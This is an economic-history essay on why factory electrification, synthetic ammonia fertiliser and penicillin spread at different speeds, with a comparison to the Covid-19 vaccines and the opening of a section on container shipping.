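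The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, among more than 3,000 North Carolina factories in other industries, those owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. The gap falls to 9 points within the same industry, and to 3 points after adjusting for the capital invested. Corporations may have electrified sooner because they could raise money more easily, but most of the gap reflects the kinds of factories they owned.

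Distance from a hydropower plant mattered more clearly. Between 1915 and 1926, factories within 30 km of a plant were more likely to be electric than those over 70 km away, but factories 30 to 70 km away were no more likely to be electric than the most distant group. In 1912 large parts of the state were far from any transmission line, so a factory there had to generate its own electricity or go without. The Southern Power Company, which sold electricity in the region, had been investing in cotton mills since 1905 to win customers.

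### Electricity's share of American growth

Researchers have also studied how much of the surge of the 1920s came from electricity. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) recalculated TFP for 38 American industries from 1899 to 1941. They allowed more than Kendrick had for the rising education of workers, which lowered estimated TFP growth in the private economy from 1.7% to 1.3% a year. Manufacturing still surged in their figures, with TFP growing by 0.7% a year in 1899–1909, not at all in 1909–19, and by 4.7% a year in 1919–29.

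Electricity's direct share of TFP growth in the private economy was 7% over the whole period and 4% in the 1920s. These figures cover only the industries that made electrical machinery or supplied electricity. If a furniture factory installs motors and makes more chairs with the same inputs, the gain counts toward the furniture industry's share. A small direct share therefore does not contradict David's argument, which is about the factories that used motors.

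To measure gains of that kind, which they call spillovers, Bakker and colleagues looked at 19 manufacturing industries. TFP growth accelerated more in industries that added more electric motor power per hour worked in the 1920s. The spillovers explain about an eighth of manufacturing's TFP growth in that decade. Spillovers and the direct effect together account for about 14% of TFP growth in the whole private economy. Bakker and colleagues found no spillovers from electricity in the 1930s, and they reject the claim that such spillovers drove American productivity growth.

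With only 19 industries, the true effect in the 1920s could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice their estimate. The method also misses any benefit that all industries shared equally. Their results imply that TFP growth would have accelerated by about 2.4 percentage points a year even in an industry that added no motor power per hour. Cheaper factory buildings or better layouts, copied from one industry to another, could explain part of that acceleration, but so could causes unrelated to electricity.

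The share is not settled. The abstract of the published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), keeps the lower TFP estimates but does not mention spillovers from electricity. Damron cites that article and David's 1990 paper as attributing between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification.

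### The grid or the factory floor

Manufacturing TFP rose less before 1920 than it should have if motors had raised each factory's productivity by 25%. Damron's estimate of a 9% gain helps explain this, because it implies that the spread of motors between 1899 and 1919 should have added only about 4% to TFP, which is within the actual rise. Motors could therefore have raised each factory's productivity soon after it installed them and still have added little to national productivity, because the gain was moderate and half of all power capacity was not yet electric.

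The same arithmetic explains little of the productivity growth in the 1920s. Motors' share of capacity rose by another 25 percentage points in that decade, which at a gain of 9% per factory would add only about 2% to manufacturing TFP, but TFP rose by about 60%. David's supporters can reply that the rest came from redesigning factories that already had motors, and neither the hydropower study nor the North Carolina records rules this out. The new labour market and better management could also have contributed.

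Another objection is that hydropower sites were unusual. Cheap power gave nearby factories the strongest reason to reorganise, so their speed is weak evidence about factories elsewhere. Power companies may also have built where power-intensive industries were about to grow anyway. Fiszbein and colleagues answer that these industries had no advantage near the future sites in 1880, and that in many places the main customers for electricity were street lighting and trams. This makes it less likely that companies chose sites for expected industrial growth, but it does not address whether factories near those sites were typical.

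Most of the gap between places near hydropower and those farther away remained in 1940, even as power lines reached the more distant places. This suggests that distance from the grid was not the main obstacle. The gap probably persisted because electricity was more expensive in those places. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from an early station paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to roughly half the average price.

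The reach of the grid and the price of power therefore explain the slow spread of motors before 1920 better than slow learning does. Factories that could buy cheap electricity seem to have gained from it before the national surge, and new cotton mills mostly chose it once it was available. Slow learning about factory design remains a plausible reason the largest gains did not come until the 1920s.

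## Synthetic ammonia from laboratory to world farming, 1909 to the 1970s

Synthetic ammonia, the basis of modern nitrogen fertiliser, moved from laboratory to factory much faster than from factory to farm. The German chemist Fritz Haber made it from nitrogen and hydrogen in the laboratory in 1909, and four years later a factory was producing 20 tons a day. Yet Vaclav Smil's *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* (1999) reports that in 1950 fewer than half of American corn fields received any inorganic nitrogen, and that inorganic fertiliser supplied less than 2% of the nitrogen on China's fields.

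Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form because strong bonds hold its atoms together in pairs. *Fixing* nitrogen means combining it with another element to make a compound that plants can use. Farmers traditionally relied on manure and on legumes such as clover, whose root bacteria fix nitrogen. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reports that by 1914 two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser came from nitrate mined in Chile. The British chemist William Crookes had warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat once those deposits ran out.

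### Making nitrogen react

The reaction is

N2 + 3H2 ⇌ 2NH3

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways, so ammonia (NH3) breaks down as well as forms. Forming ammonia turns four volumes of gas into two, so high pressure favours it. It also gives off heat, so a low temperature favours ammonia too, but cool nitrogen hardly reacts. Heating the gases speeds up the reaction but leaves less ammonia at the end. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without being consumed, so the process can run at a lower temperature.

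In early experiments at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, Haber obtained only 0.005% ammonia. He later calculated that the share could reach about 8% at 600°C and 200 atmospheres. When the share is small, it is roughly proportional to pressure, so at 600°C and one atmosphere it would be only about 0.05%.

Even when the mixture reaches 8% ammonia, about 85% of the original gas has not reacted. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol therefore built a loop. They cooled the mixture until the ammonia turned to liquid, drew off the liquid, and pumped the remaining gas back over the catalyst with fresh gas. Heat from the outgoing gas warmed the incoming gas.

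On 1 July 1909 three men from BASF, a German dye manufacturer, came to see Haber's apparatus, which was less than a metre high. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Carl Bosch, the firm's nitrogen specialist, had to leave before Haber's team repaired it. His colleagues stayed and saw liquid ammonia appear the next day. Haber had shown that the process could run continuously, but only on a tiny scale and with a very rare catalyst. BASF's head of research still preferred to fix nitrogen with electric arcs.

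### From bench to factory in four years

BASF needed cheap hydrogen, a practical catalyst and equipment that could withstand high pressure. Bosch (1932) describes how his teams worked on all three at once in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*.

Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms. The chemist Alwin Mittasch led the search for a substitute, using 24 small test reactors that ran day and night. After more than 2,000 tests, his team found in 1910 that iron worked well when mixed with small amounts of other substances. BASF kept testing and eventually ran 20,000 tests in all. Chemists could not explain why the mixtures worked until years later, much as engineers had built high-pressure steam engines before they had a theory of heat.

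Building the equipment was harder. BASF's first two production tubes had steel walls about 30 mm thick, and each burst after 80 hours. Bosch's team first suspected nitrogen but found none when they analyzed the damaged steel. Bosch, who had begun his career as a metallurgist, then had the metal examined under a microscope. Hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. It had also formed methane, which was trapped in the metal and cracked it under pressure.

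Bosch's team found no affordable metal that could both hold the pressure and resist hot hydrogen, so he used two layers. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick steel jacket around it bore the pressure. A little hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but it escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could do damage. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911.

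BASF at first heated the reactors from outside, which weakened the jackets until some exploded, so it moved the heating inside. Existing compressors could run for at most half a day without stopping, and BASF spent years developing ones that could run for six months.

BASF began production at Oppau, near its main works, on 9 September 1913. Finding the catalyst and solving the hydrogen problem had taken 20 months from Haber's demonstration, and designing and building a full-sized plant took another 30. The firm put far more scientists on the problem than most inventors could afford. It also had an existing market, because it turned the ammonia into ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser that gasworks already sold and farmers already knew how to use.

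### World output and use

The table shows that nitrogen fertiliser spread more slowly before 1950 than in the following decades. The figures measure slightly different things, so only the large changes are meaningful.

| Date | Nitrogen, million tons a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | under 0.5 | Inorganic fertiliser, none from synthetic ammonia |
| 1913 | 0.006 | Oppau's first output, at an annual rate |
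| About 1928 | 1.7 | World output from all industrial sources and Chile |
| 1950 | 3.7 | Fertiliser use |
| 1960s | 13 | Synthetic ammonia output |
| Late 1980s | nearly 80 | Fertiliser use |
| Late 1990s | 85 | Fertiliser use |
| 2005 | 100 | Synthetic nitrogen used in farming |

The figures for 1900 and the late twentieth century come from Smil (2002), *Nitrogen and Food Production*. The 1950 figure follows from his estimate that use in the late 1990s was about 23 times as high. The 1928 total comes from the Southland Times (1929), a New Zealand newspaper, and the 2005 figure comes from Erisman (2008), *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*. The 1960s figure is a rough calculation from data in Rouwenhorst, Travis and Lefferts (2022), *1921–2021*, which reports that hydropowered plants made 0.65 million tons of ammonia a year, about 4% of the world total.

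Nitrogen supply grew substantially between 1928 and 1950, at almost 4% a year. Over the next four decades, use grew even faster, at more than 8% a year.

### War, secrecy and the Depression

The First World War increased ammonia production but diverted much of it from farming to explosives. Explosives need nitric acid, which Germany had made mainly from Chilean nitrate. By the end of 1914 the British navy had cut off that supply, and Germany expanded its ammonia industry to replace the nitrate. The United States government paid for two nitrogen plants in Alabama and promised they would make fertiliser after the war. According to Climate & Capitalism's *How capitalism solved the nitrogen crisis* (2019), the war ended before the plants began production, and they were never converted to make fertiliser.

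Until 1920 only Germany made synthetic ammonia, and BASF refused to share its methods, so chemists elsewhere had to develop their own. In Italy, Luigi Casale had a process ready by 1921 and licensed it abroad. Three Japanese delegations went to see it that year, and a plant using it opened in Japan in late 1923. In the United States, an army laboratory gave its research to industry for free. Lack of know-how delayed production outside Germany by up to eight years, although the war would have caused some of that delay anyway.

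Synthetic ammonia also had competitors. Coke ovens and gasworks produced ammonia as a by-product, Norwegian plants fixed nitrogen with electric arcs, and factories in several countries made calcium cyanamide, a fertiliser, by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. In the Southland Times figures, synthetic ammonia products supplied about 35% of the world's nitrogen, Chile 24%, by-product ammonia 24% and cyanamide 12%. Farmers could often buy nitrogen from other sources, so synthetic ammonia's early growth came partly from replacing them.

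World nitrogen output rose by 34% in the year covered by those figures, and by the end of the 1920s the industry had too much capacity. The Depression then lowered crop prices and left farmers with less money for fertiliser. Smil blames the Depression and then the Second World War for halting the expansion that had begun in the early 1920s.

By a rough calculation, the Depression and the Second World War delayed the growth of nitrogen supply by about twelve years. If supply had grown after 1928 as fast as fertiliser use did after 1950, it would have reached the 1950 level in about 1938. The true delay was probably shorter, because the world's population was growing more slowly before 1950 and farmers had less need to raise yields.

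### Cheaper hydrogen and larger plants

Hydrogen was the largest cost of making ammonia. BASF got it from coal and steam:

C + 2H2O → CO2 + 2H2

Natural gas, which is mostly methane, yields twice as much hydrogen for each atom of carbon:

CH4 + 2H2O → CO2 + 4H2

Gas also contains less sulphur than coal, so it needs less cleaning to avoid poisoning the catalyst. Six American plants built during the Second World War used a gas-based method developed by the British company ICI. Rouwenhorst and colleagues estimate that coal-based plants in the 1920s used 95 to 100 gigajoules of energy per ton of ammonia, compared with 55 for the first gas-based ones. At first, only some countries had cheap gas. Others continued to use coal or hydropower, and Egypt opened a large hydropower-based plant as late as 1960.

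Plants also became much larger. Until the 1960s a big ammonia factory usually had several production lines, each making 250 to 300 tons a day. In the mid-1960s, according to AIChE's *Introduction to Ammonia Production* (2016), the engineering firm M.W. Kellogg designed a plant at Texas City with a single line that made 544 tons a day. It used centrifugal compressors, which move gas with spinning blades and can handle far more of it than piston compressors can. Waste heat made steam to drive machinery. These early single-line plants used 30 to 40 gigajoules of energy per ton of ammonia.

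Larger plants also cost less to build per ton of capacity. The cost of equipment for making hydrogen from fossil fuels rises roughly with capacity to the power of 0.6, so equipment for 1,000 tons a day costs about 2.3 times as much as equipment for 250 tons (4^0.6), or 43% less per ton.

Fertiliser use was growing quickly before Kellogg built a single-line plant, so these plants cannot have started the post-war boom, though they made further growth cheaper. Natural gas, along with the end of the war and rising demand for food, better explains the early growth in the United States.

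### Crops that could use more nitrogen

Cheap fertiliser is of little use to farmers growing traditional wheat and rice. These plants are tall, and heavy doses of nitrogen make them grow taller and carry heavier heads of grain. Many then fall over, which farmers call lodging, and much of the harvest is lost.

It pays to apply another kilogram of nitrogen if

extra grain × price of grain > price of nitrogen

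Suppose a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 8 kg of wheat (the figures here are illustrative). On a hectare of tall wheat, each of the first 40 kg of nitrogen adds 15 kg of grain, but each kilogram beyond that adds only 3 kg because plants start to fall over. The farmer stops at 40 kg. Halving the price of nitrogen would not lead the farmer to buy more, since another kilogram would still cost more than the grain it adds. A short variety that gains 12 kg of grain from each kilogram of nitrogen up to 120 kg would triple the amount worth buying, even at the original price. If the price of wheat halves instead, as it might in a depression, nitrogen costs as much as 16 kg of wheat, more than the grain it adds to either variety.

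Breeders developed short wheat largely from Norin 10, a Japanese variety released in 1935. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, used Norin 10 to breed short wheats that farmers there began planting in the early 1960s. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short rice, in 1966. Farmers in India, Pakistan and the Philippines quickly adopted such varieties. The new seed and the fertiliser were complementary investments, since each was worth much less without the other.

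A lack of suitable crop varieties can't explain the wait everywhere. American farmers had been switching to hybrid corn since the 1930s, yet in 1950 they applied less than 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare of corn. By the late 1990s they applied 140 kg, and yields had risen from less than 2.5 tons per hectare to 8. Breeding, machinery and other changes also contributed to the higher yields.

Farmers also had to get the fertiliser and pay for it. Ammonium sulphate is only 21% nitrogen, so supplying 100 kg of nitrogen means moving almost half a ton of fertiliser. Urea, a more concentrated fertiliser made from ammonia and carbon dioxide, supplies the same amount in about 217 kg. The difference in weight matters a great deal where roads are poor. Farmers buy fertiliser months before they sell the crop, so those without savings need credit, and a drought can leave them with a debt and no harvest. The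 delay these problems caused is difficult to estimate, because governments often introduced credit, subsidies, irrigation and new seed together.

### China's thirteen plants

Fertiliser supply could grow quickly when a government made it a priority, as China's did. In 1973, soon after President Nixon's visit reopened trade with the United States, China bought thirteen large fertiliser plants from American, Dutch, Japanese and French suppliers. According to CCCME, a Chinese trade association, each plant could make 1,000 tons of ammonia a day and turn it into urea. Ten used natural gas and three used light oil.

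If the thirteen plants ran for 300 days a year, they could fix about 3.2 million tons of nitrogen annually, close to what all the world's farmers had used in 1950. They had produced 15.58 million tons of urea by the end of 1980, according to a Chinese account published by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. That urea contained about 7 million tons of nitrogen.

China could use it because its breeders had already introduced short rice varieties by the early 1960s, much of its farmland had irrigation, and farmers had little land per person. China also had experience making ammonia. A British-designed plant had opened in Sichuan in 1966, and Wang (2004) notes that building such plants trained many technical staff.

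The imported plants were only part of the increase. China had also built more than 1,300 small nitrogen plants over about two decades, each making 5,000 to 20,000 tons a year. Even at 5,000 tons each, the small plants could produce more in total than the thirteen large ones. By the late 1990s inorganic fertiliser supplied 75% of the nitrogen on China's fields.

### The half-century lag

How long synthetic ammonia took to matter depends on the measure. The first factory came four years after Haber's demonstration in 1909, and synthetic ammonia was the world's largest source of industrial nitrogen within about twenty years. The half-century lag that people sometimes cite is roughly right if it runs to the rapid growth of world fertiliser use in the 1950s and 1960s. *Enriching the Earth* (Smil, 2004) also describes the spread of ammonia production from 1918 to 1950 as slow. Heavy use in China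 came more than sixty years after the demonstration.

The half-century is therefore based on intensity of use across the whole world, and some countries started earlier. German farmers already bought large amounts of Chilean nitrate before 1914, and Germany was still the largest producer of fixed nitrogen in 1934. Dutch farmers used more nitrogen per hectare than almost anyone else before the Second World War, and cheap coke-oven gas helped the Netherlands to make its own ammonia. Japan, where farmland was scarce, was the third-largest producer by 1934, with about 200,000 tons of ammonia a year. Japanese farmers had short crop varieties that responded well to fertilizer decades before most of the rest of Asia.

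Synthetic ammonia took decades to spread partly because the world had little need for it at first. In 1900 there were about 0.52 hectares of cropland per person, compared with about 0.25 by the end of the century. Where land was plentiful, farmers could grow more food by ploughing more of it or restore nitrogen to the soil by planting clover. These alternatives became less adequate as population grew from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6 billion in 1999 and people ate more meat.

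### How many people depend on it

About half of the world's population, or about four billion people, now depends on synthetic nitrogen for food, according to Rouwenhorst and colleagues. Smil put the share at about 40% in the late 1990s, and Erisman put it at 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

In Smil's calculation, synthetic fertiliser supplied 44 to 51% of the nitrogen that crops received, and crops, including those fed to animals, supplied about 85% of the protein in human food. Multiplying the two shares gives 37 to 43% as the proportion of food protein that depended on synthetic fertiliser. As a check, he estimated that the farming methods of 1900, used on all of today's cropland, could feed about 3.2 billion people on the poor diets of 1900, or 2.4 billion on modern average diets.

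Even on these estimates, a small fall in fertiliser use would not starve half of humanity. Smil thinks rich countries could cut their use by half or more and still eat adequately, because much of their fertiliser goes into producing meat and exports. Much of the nitrogen also never ends up in food that people eat. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tons of synthetic nitrogen, while people consumed only 17 million tons in crops, dairy products and meat.

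The estimates also don't show how many fewer people would be alive if Haber had failed. Other ways of fixing nitrogen already existed, and in the 1920s the cyanamide process used slightly less energy per unit of nitrogen than making ammonia with hydropower. But the cyanamide process required more capital, and some farmers disliked its dusty product. Without synthetic ammonia, the world would probably have had less fertiliser, at a higher price.

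## Penicillin from 1928 to mass production

Penicillin's long delay came at the start, whereas synthetic ammonia reached a factory within four years and then took decades to spread. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that bacteria would not grow near a mould that had contaminated one of his culture plates. Nobody showed that the mould's product could cure an infected animal until May 1940. Four years later, American factories were making enough penicillin for the Allied armies.

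| Stage | Dates | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and first paper | September 1928 to June 1929 | 9 months | Laboratory tests |
| Little work on penicillin as a treatment | 1929 to 1939 | 10 years | Nobody had purified it or tried it on infected animals |
| Purification, mouse tests and first patients at Oxford | 1939 to 1941 | 2 years | Working out the extraction, then growing enough mould |
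| American scale-up | July 1941 to mid-1944 | 3 years | Raising yields and building plants |
| Release to civilians | Mid-1944 to 1945 | Up to a year | The armed forces had priority |

### The idle decade

Fleming found that the mould's juice stopped several dangerous bacteria and did not harm rabbits or white blood cells. But he did not report testing it on infected animals (Short 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). He was more interested in using it to separate bacteria in the laboratory. His assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley, could not isolate the active substance, and both left for other jobs. They had found that penicillin dissolved in ether, a property later essential for extracting it, but Fleming's 1929 paper wrongly said that it did not dissolve in ether.

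In 1932 the biochemist Harold Raistrick confirmed that penicillin was chemically unstable, which gave others reason to doubt it could become a medicine. From 1935 doctors had the sulphonamides, the first widely effective drugs against bacterial infections.

This delay occurred largely because nobody knew that penicillin could cure an infection. The experiment that eventually showed it took less than a day. The mould was easy to get. Georges Dreyer, a professor at Oxford, obtained a sample in 1930, and his department was still growing it when the later Oxford team needed some. However, Fleming could not easily have run the same experiment in 1929, because he had no stable extract to inject. The Oxford team also relied on freeze-drying, then a new technique.

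### Purification at Oxford

In 1939 the biochemist Ernst Chain and his head of department, Howard Florey, chose penicillin as one of three natural antibacterial substances to study. Chain later recalled that they did not have a medicine in mind when they started.

The team filtered the mould's juice, chilled it and made it acidic, and the penicillin then moved into a solvent floating on top. Craddock and Ridley had been unable to get it out of the solvent. Norman Heatley, another biochemist on the team, reasoned that it would move back into alkaline water, and it did. Freeze-drying then removed the water without the heat that would have destroyed the drug.

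On 25 May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By half past three the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive. In a larger test that July, all 25 untreated mice died within 16 hours, while 24 of the 25 treated mice were alive ten days later. The team published its results in August. Researchers at Columbia University in New York read the paper, grew their own mould and gave penicillin to two patients in October, seven weeks after publication.

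A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so the team needed far more penicillin to treat people. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe face infection. He began to improve within a day. The team extracted some penicillin from his urine to reuse, but the supply still ran out, and he died in March. Florey could not persuade British drug companies to mass-produce penicillin, so he and Heatley flew to the United States at the end of June.

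### Getting more from the mould

The Oxford team's mould made very little penicillin. It needed air, so the team grew it on the surface of shallow liquid, and each batch took ten to twenty days. Stray bacteria could ruin a batch, because some make an enzyme that destroys penicillin.

Researchers measured penicillin in units of antibacterial strength, and a milligram of the pure drug contained about 2,000 units. Treating one patient took about a million units. In October 1942 a British firm sent Oxford its first 680 litres of mould broth, which contained 6.1 million units, enough to treat about six patients if none was lost in extraction.

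Florey and Heatley took the problem to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which looked for new uses for farm products. Andrew Moyer, its expert on feeding moulds, tried adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, to the mould's culture. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, this raised the yield tenfold, and adding milk sugar then doubled it. The laboratory was in a corn-growing region and routinely tried corn steep liquor in its experiments, so its location helped the penicillin work.

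The Peoria laboratory also tried growing the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on a surface. A tank takes up far less space than thousands of bottles, but at first the mould grew poorly under liquid. The laboratory therefore looked for better strains, and army pilots brought back samples from several continents. Nearly all the strains it tested made some penicillin, but very few came close to the best ones already in use, according to *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum*. The best new strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market in 1943.

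Other researchers then exposed the cantaloupe strain to X-rays and ultraviolet light. They could not choose which mutations this would cause, so they had to grow the survivors and measure how much penicillin each one made. The table gives approximate yields.

| Mould and method | Penicillin per litre of broth |
|---|---|
| First deep-tank trials at Peoria | 2 mg |
| Surface culture at the same time | 10 mg |
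| Cantaloupe strain | 150 mg |
| Mutant produced with X-rays | 300 mg |
| Further mutant produced with ultraviolet light | up to 550 mg |

At the last of these yields, a litre of broth held enough penicillin to treat one patient, but the strain that produced it arrived only as the war was ending. *Exploring and dissecting genome-wide gene expression responses of Penicillium chrysogenum* reports that breeders eventually raised productivity more than a thousandfold over the wild cantaloupe strain in the years after the war.

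A deep tank also needed a constant supply of air, which had to be sterile to keep out bacteria. Blowing air through corn steep liquor made it foam, so engineers added an antifoaming chemical. They also had to stir and cool the broth. Some of this work was familiar. *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (Bud, 2011) argues that histories of penicillin tend to overlook what American and European firms had learned before the war from using moulds to make citric and gluconic acids. Pfizer, then a small New York chemical company, had made citric acid this way since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*.

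Pfizer started its first 7,600-litre penicillin tank in August 1943. In September it bought a disused ice factory nearby, and it opened a full-scale plant there on 1 March 1944. Using an existing building helped keep construction to about five months.

### Output and price

| Year | US output, billion units | Treatments at a million units each | Government price per million units |
|---|---|---|---|
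| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 | $200 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million | – |
| 1945 (estimate) | 6,852 | 6.9 million | $6 |

Output rose about eightyfold in 1944 and fourfold in 1945. The fall in price slightly understates the fall in production cost, because the 1943 price of $200 did not cover the cost of production. Prices by weight are less useful, since early penicillin was mostly impurities. Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* (1943) put the cost at about $18,000 a pound.

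American penicillin production met military demand in 1944 and was large enough for general civilian use in 1945, according to *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025). The armed forces took 85% of output in 1944 and 30% in 1945.

### What the American government did

In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Committee on Medical Research to fund and direct research for the war. The armed forces told it which problems mattered most, panels of outside scientists graded the proposals, and the committee could expand or end a project as results came in. Gross and Sampat count about 570 contracts with outside researchers, worth around $400 million in 2024 dollars. That was far more than the government had ever spent on medical research, but less than 1% of the National Institutes of Health's current annual budget.

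The committee paid for little of the research on growing the mould. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, considers coordination its most important early role. In October 1941 the committee asked Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to pool what they learned. Merck was willing but worried that sharing would break the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to collude, and the other three were noncommittal. In 1942 Merck and Squibb agreed to exchange research, and Pfizer joined them later that year. All these firms paid for their own work on natural penicillin and declined government research contracts, perhaps because the contracts would have limited their patent rights.

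Those in charge of the programme complained that the firms shared too little, though later accounts sometimes credit its success to open exchange among them. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, wrote in 1943 that companies had not made their manufacturing methods generally available. Albert Elder, who coordinated production, later said that freer exchange would have sped up the work. Formal antitrust relief came late. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) gives two dates from other historians, December 1943 and June 1944. Pfizer was already converting its ice factory by the earlier date, so the relief cannot explain most of the technical progress.

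The government also controlled the tests. By the end of 1942 there was only enough penicillin for about 100 patients. The committee spent about 8% of its budget on penicillin for trials and decided which doctors received it. This kept hospitals from using up the supply without recording the results. The early tests were simple by modern standards. In 1943 army doctors at a hospital in Utah gave penicillin to wounded soldiers whose bone infections had not responded to sulphonamides. The doctors had no comparison group, but Short reports that the results persuaded the army that penicillin was vital.

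The War Production Board then took over for mass production. It contacted 175 possible producers and chose about 20, according to the historian Peter Neushul, whose work Gross and Sampat use. The board helped the chosen companies get scarce equipment and building materials. The government built six plants for $7.6 million and later sold them for $3.4 million to the companies that ran them. Companies built another sixteen for $22.6 million, and the government let them deduct most of that cost from their taxable profits over five years instead of the usual twelve to fifteen. It also bought penicillin at prices that covered costs plus a profit. Companies could therefore build plants without worrying much about finding buyers, which removed a common reason for waiting.

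### A thousand chemists and the synthetic route

The committee preferred to make penicillin chemically, without mould. Sampat reports that the committee spent more on this research than on natural penicillin and considered it the surer way to mass production. This was reasonable when mould yields were tiny and the product was impure. In late 1943 the government began signing contracts with nine companies and two universities, and British laboratories worked on the same problem. According to Swann, John Sheehan, a chemist at Merck during the war, later claimed that at least 1,000 chemists took part.

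Chemists first had to find out what penicillin was. Early samples were so impure that they missed the sulphur in the molecule. British and American teams were also studying slightly different compounds, because the mould attaches a different group of atoms depending on what it feeds on. In 1943 Chain and his Oxford colleague Edward Abraham proposed that the molecule contained an unusual ring of four atoms, called a beta-lactam ring. Merck's chemists could not confirm this, but Dorothy Hodgkin did so at Oxford in 1945 with X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays.

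The four-atom ring is fragile, and the usual ways of joining its parts tend to break it. Merck reported making some penicillin in January 1944, and an Oxford group reported the same in March, but their reactions produced only traces. There was still no practical process in December 1945, when, according to Short, the American government withdrew its support. Sheehan took up the problem again in 1948 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed gentler reactions, and completed the first total synthesis in 1957. Even his method was unsuitable for mass production, and manufacturers still grow the mould. The wartime research proved useful later, when chemists learned to make new drugs by modifying natural penicillin.

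Hopes for a synthetic drug also delayed production of natural penicillin in at least one place. In August 1941 Florey asked the Connaught Laboratories in Toronto to produce it. The director refused, partly because he expected chemists to synthesise it soon. The laboratories agreed to mass-produce it only in 1943, after successful trials.

This episode is some evidence that more brainpower alone would not have produced enough penicillin for the war. It is not conclusive, because the chemists did lack knowledge, and one far more able chemist might have found Sheehan's reactions in 1944 when a thousand people working for two years did not. But even with the chemistry solved, cost would still have been a problem, and mould was already becoming a cheap source. New ideas, such as using corn steep liquor, helped more with growing the mould, though testing each one took as long as the mould took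 to grow, and after a successful test, manufacturers still had to build a production plant.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 make it easier to separate design time from testing time. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January. Two days later, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled the genetic sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, the main trial began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Of the 342 days from the genome's release to authorisation, two were spent on design and 144 came after the main trial began.

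The two days covered only the last step of the design. Researchers had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, and to deliver it into cells. They had also worked out how to stabilise the key protein of related coronaviruses.

The vaccine's main trial took months because it depended on people catching the disease. About 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and most would have stayed healthy in either case. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's effectiveness was 1 − 11/185, or 94%. A larger trial or deliberate infection of volunteers could have produced those cases sooner, but a cleverer vaccine design would not have. Penicillin was easier to test because its first patients were already seriously ill, and doctors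 could see within days whether they improved.

Manufacturers prepared for production during the trials, often with government money or advance orders, so that doses would be ready if the results were good. Supply was still limited, and Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble obtaining raw materials.

### What wartime urgency can prove

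The American programme shows that a drug can go from a few grams to mass production in three years. The government shortened the process by paying for several approaches at once and by helping companies build plants while researchers were still improving the strains. It accepted that some of the money would be wasted, and most of the money for synthetic penicillin was.

Penicillin's success does not prove that urgency works for every invention. The same committee spent over 20% of its budget on malaria, and its researchers tested or made more than 14,000 compounds in search of a new drug. The army came to rely on atabrine, a German drug sold in the United States since the early 1930s, after research established a safe and effective dose. Chloroquine, a better drug that the programme also studied, came too late for the war. Penicillin is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence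 of how crash programmes usually turn out. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat also caution against generalising from the war to other settings.

Other countries had at least as much reason to hurry. Britain had been at war for two years longer than the United States, but it made only 3.5 billion units of penicillin in 1943, a sixth of American output. Its firms faced bombing and shortages, and they were still growing the mould on surfaces. Germany still had only very limited supplies for injection in October 1944. Short attributes the delay largely to the country's commitment to sulphonamides, a German invention.

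Australia started after the United States, and knowledge from abroad let it produce penicillin within months. Its government decided to make the drug in mid-1943 and sent two men to the United States, where they visited factories and collected mould cultures. Australian penicillin began reaching troops in New Guinea that December. The mould was grown in bottles and flasks, and by 1944 output was enough for only about 400 treatments a week. Large-scale production in deep tanks did not begin in Australia until 1948.

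We also cannot tell from the war how long penicillin would have taken in peacetime. Doctors at Columbia were treating patients more than a year before the United States entered the war, so development would probably have continued without it, though with less money and fewer plants. The war did not prompt the work at Oxford either, which Florey and Chain had planned as a long-term study of antibacterial substances. Urgency could speed up production once the mouse tests had shown that penicillin worked, but it would have made little difference in 1935, when nobody had a good reason to build a penicillin factory.

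## Container shipping, 1956 to the 1980s

Container shipping needed no scientific discovery. A container is a metal box, and American, British and French railways had experimented with such boxes before the Second World War. Yet the first successful container ships did not sail until 1956, and regular services across the Atlantic began in 1966. It took until 1977 for about half the world's countries to have a container port.

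### Loading a ship by hand

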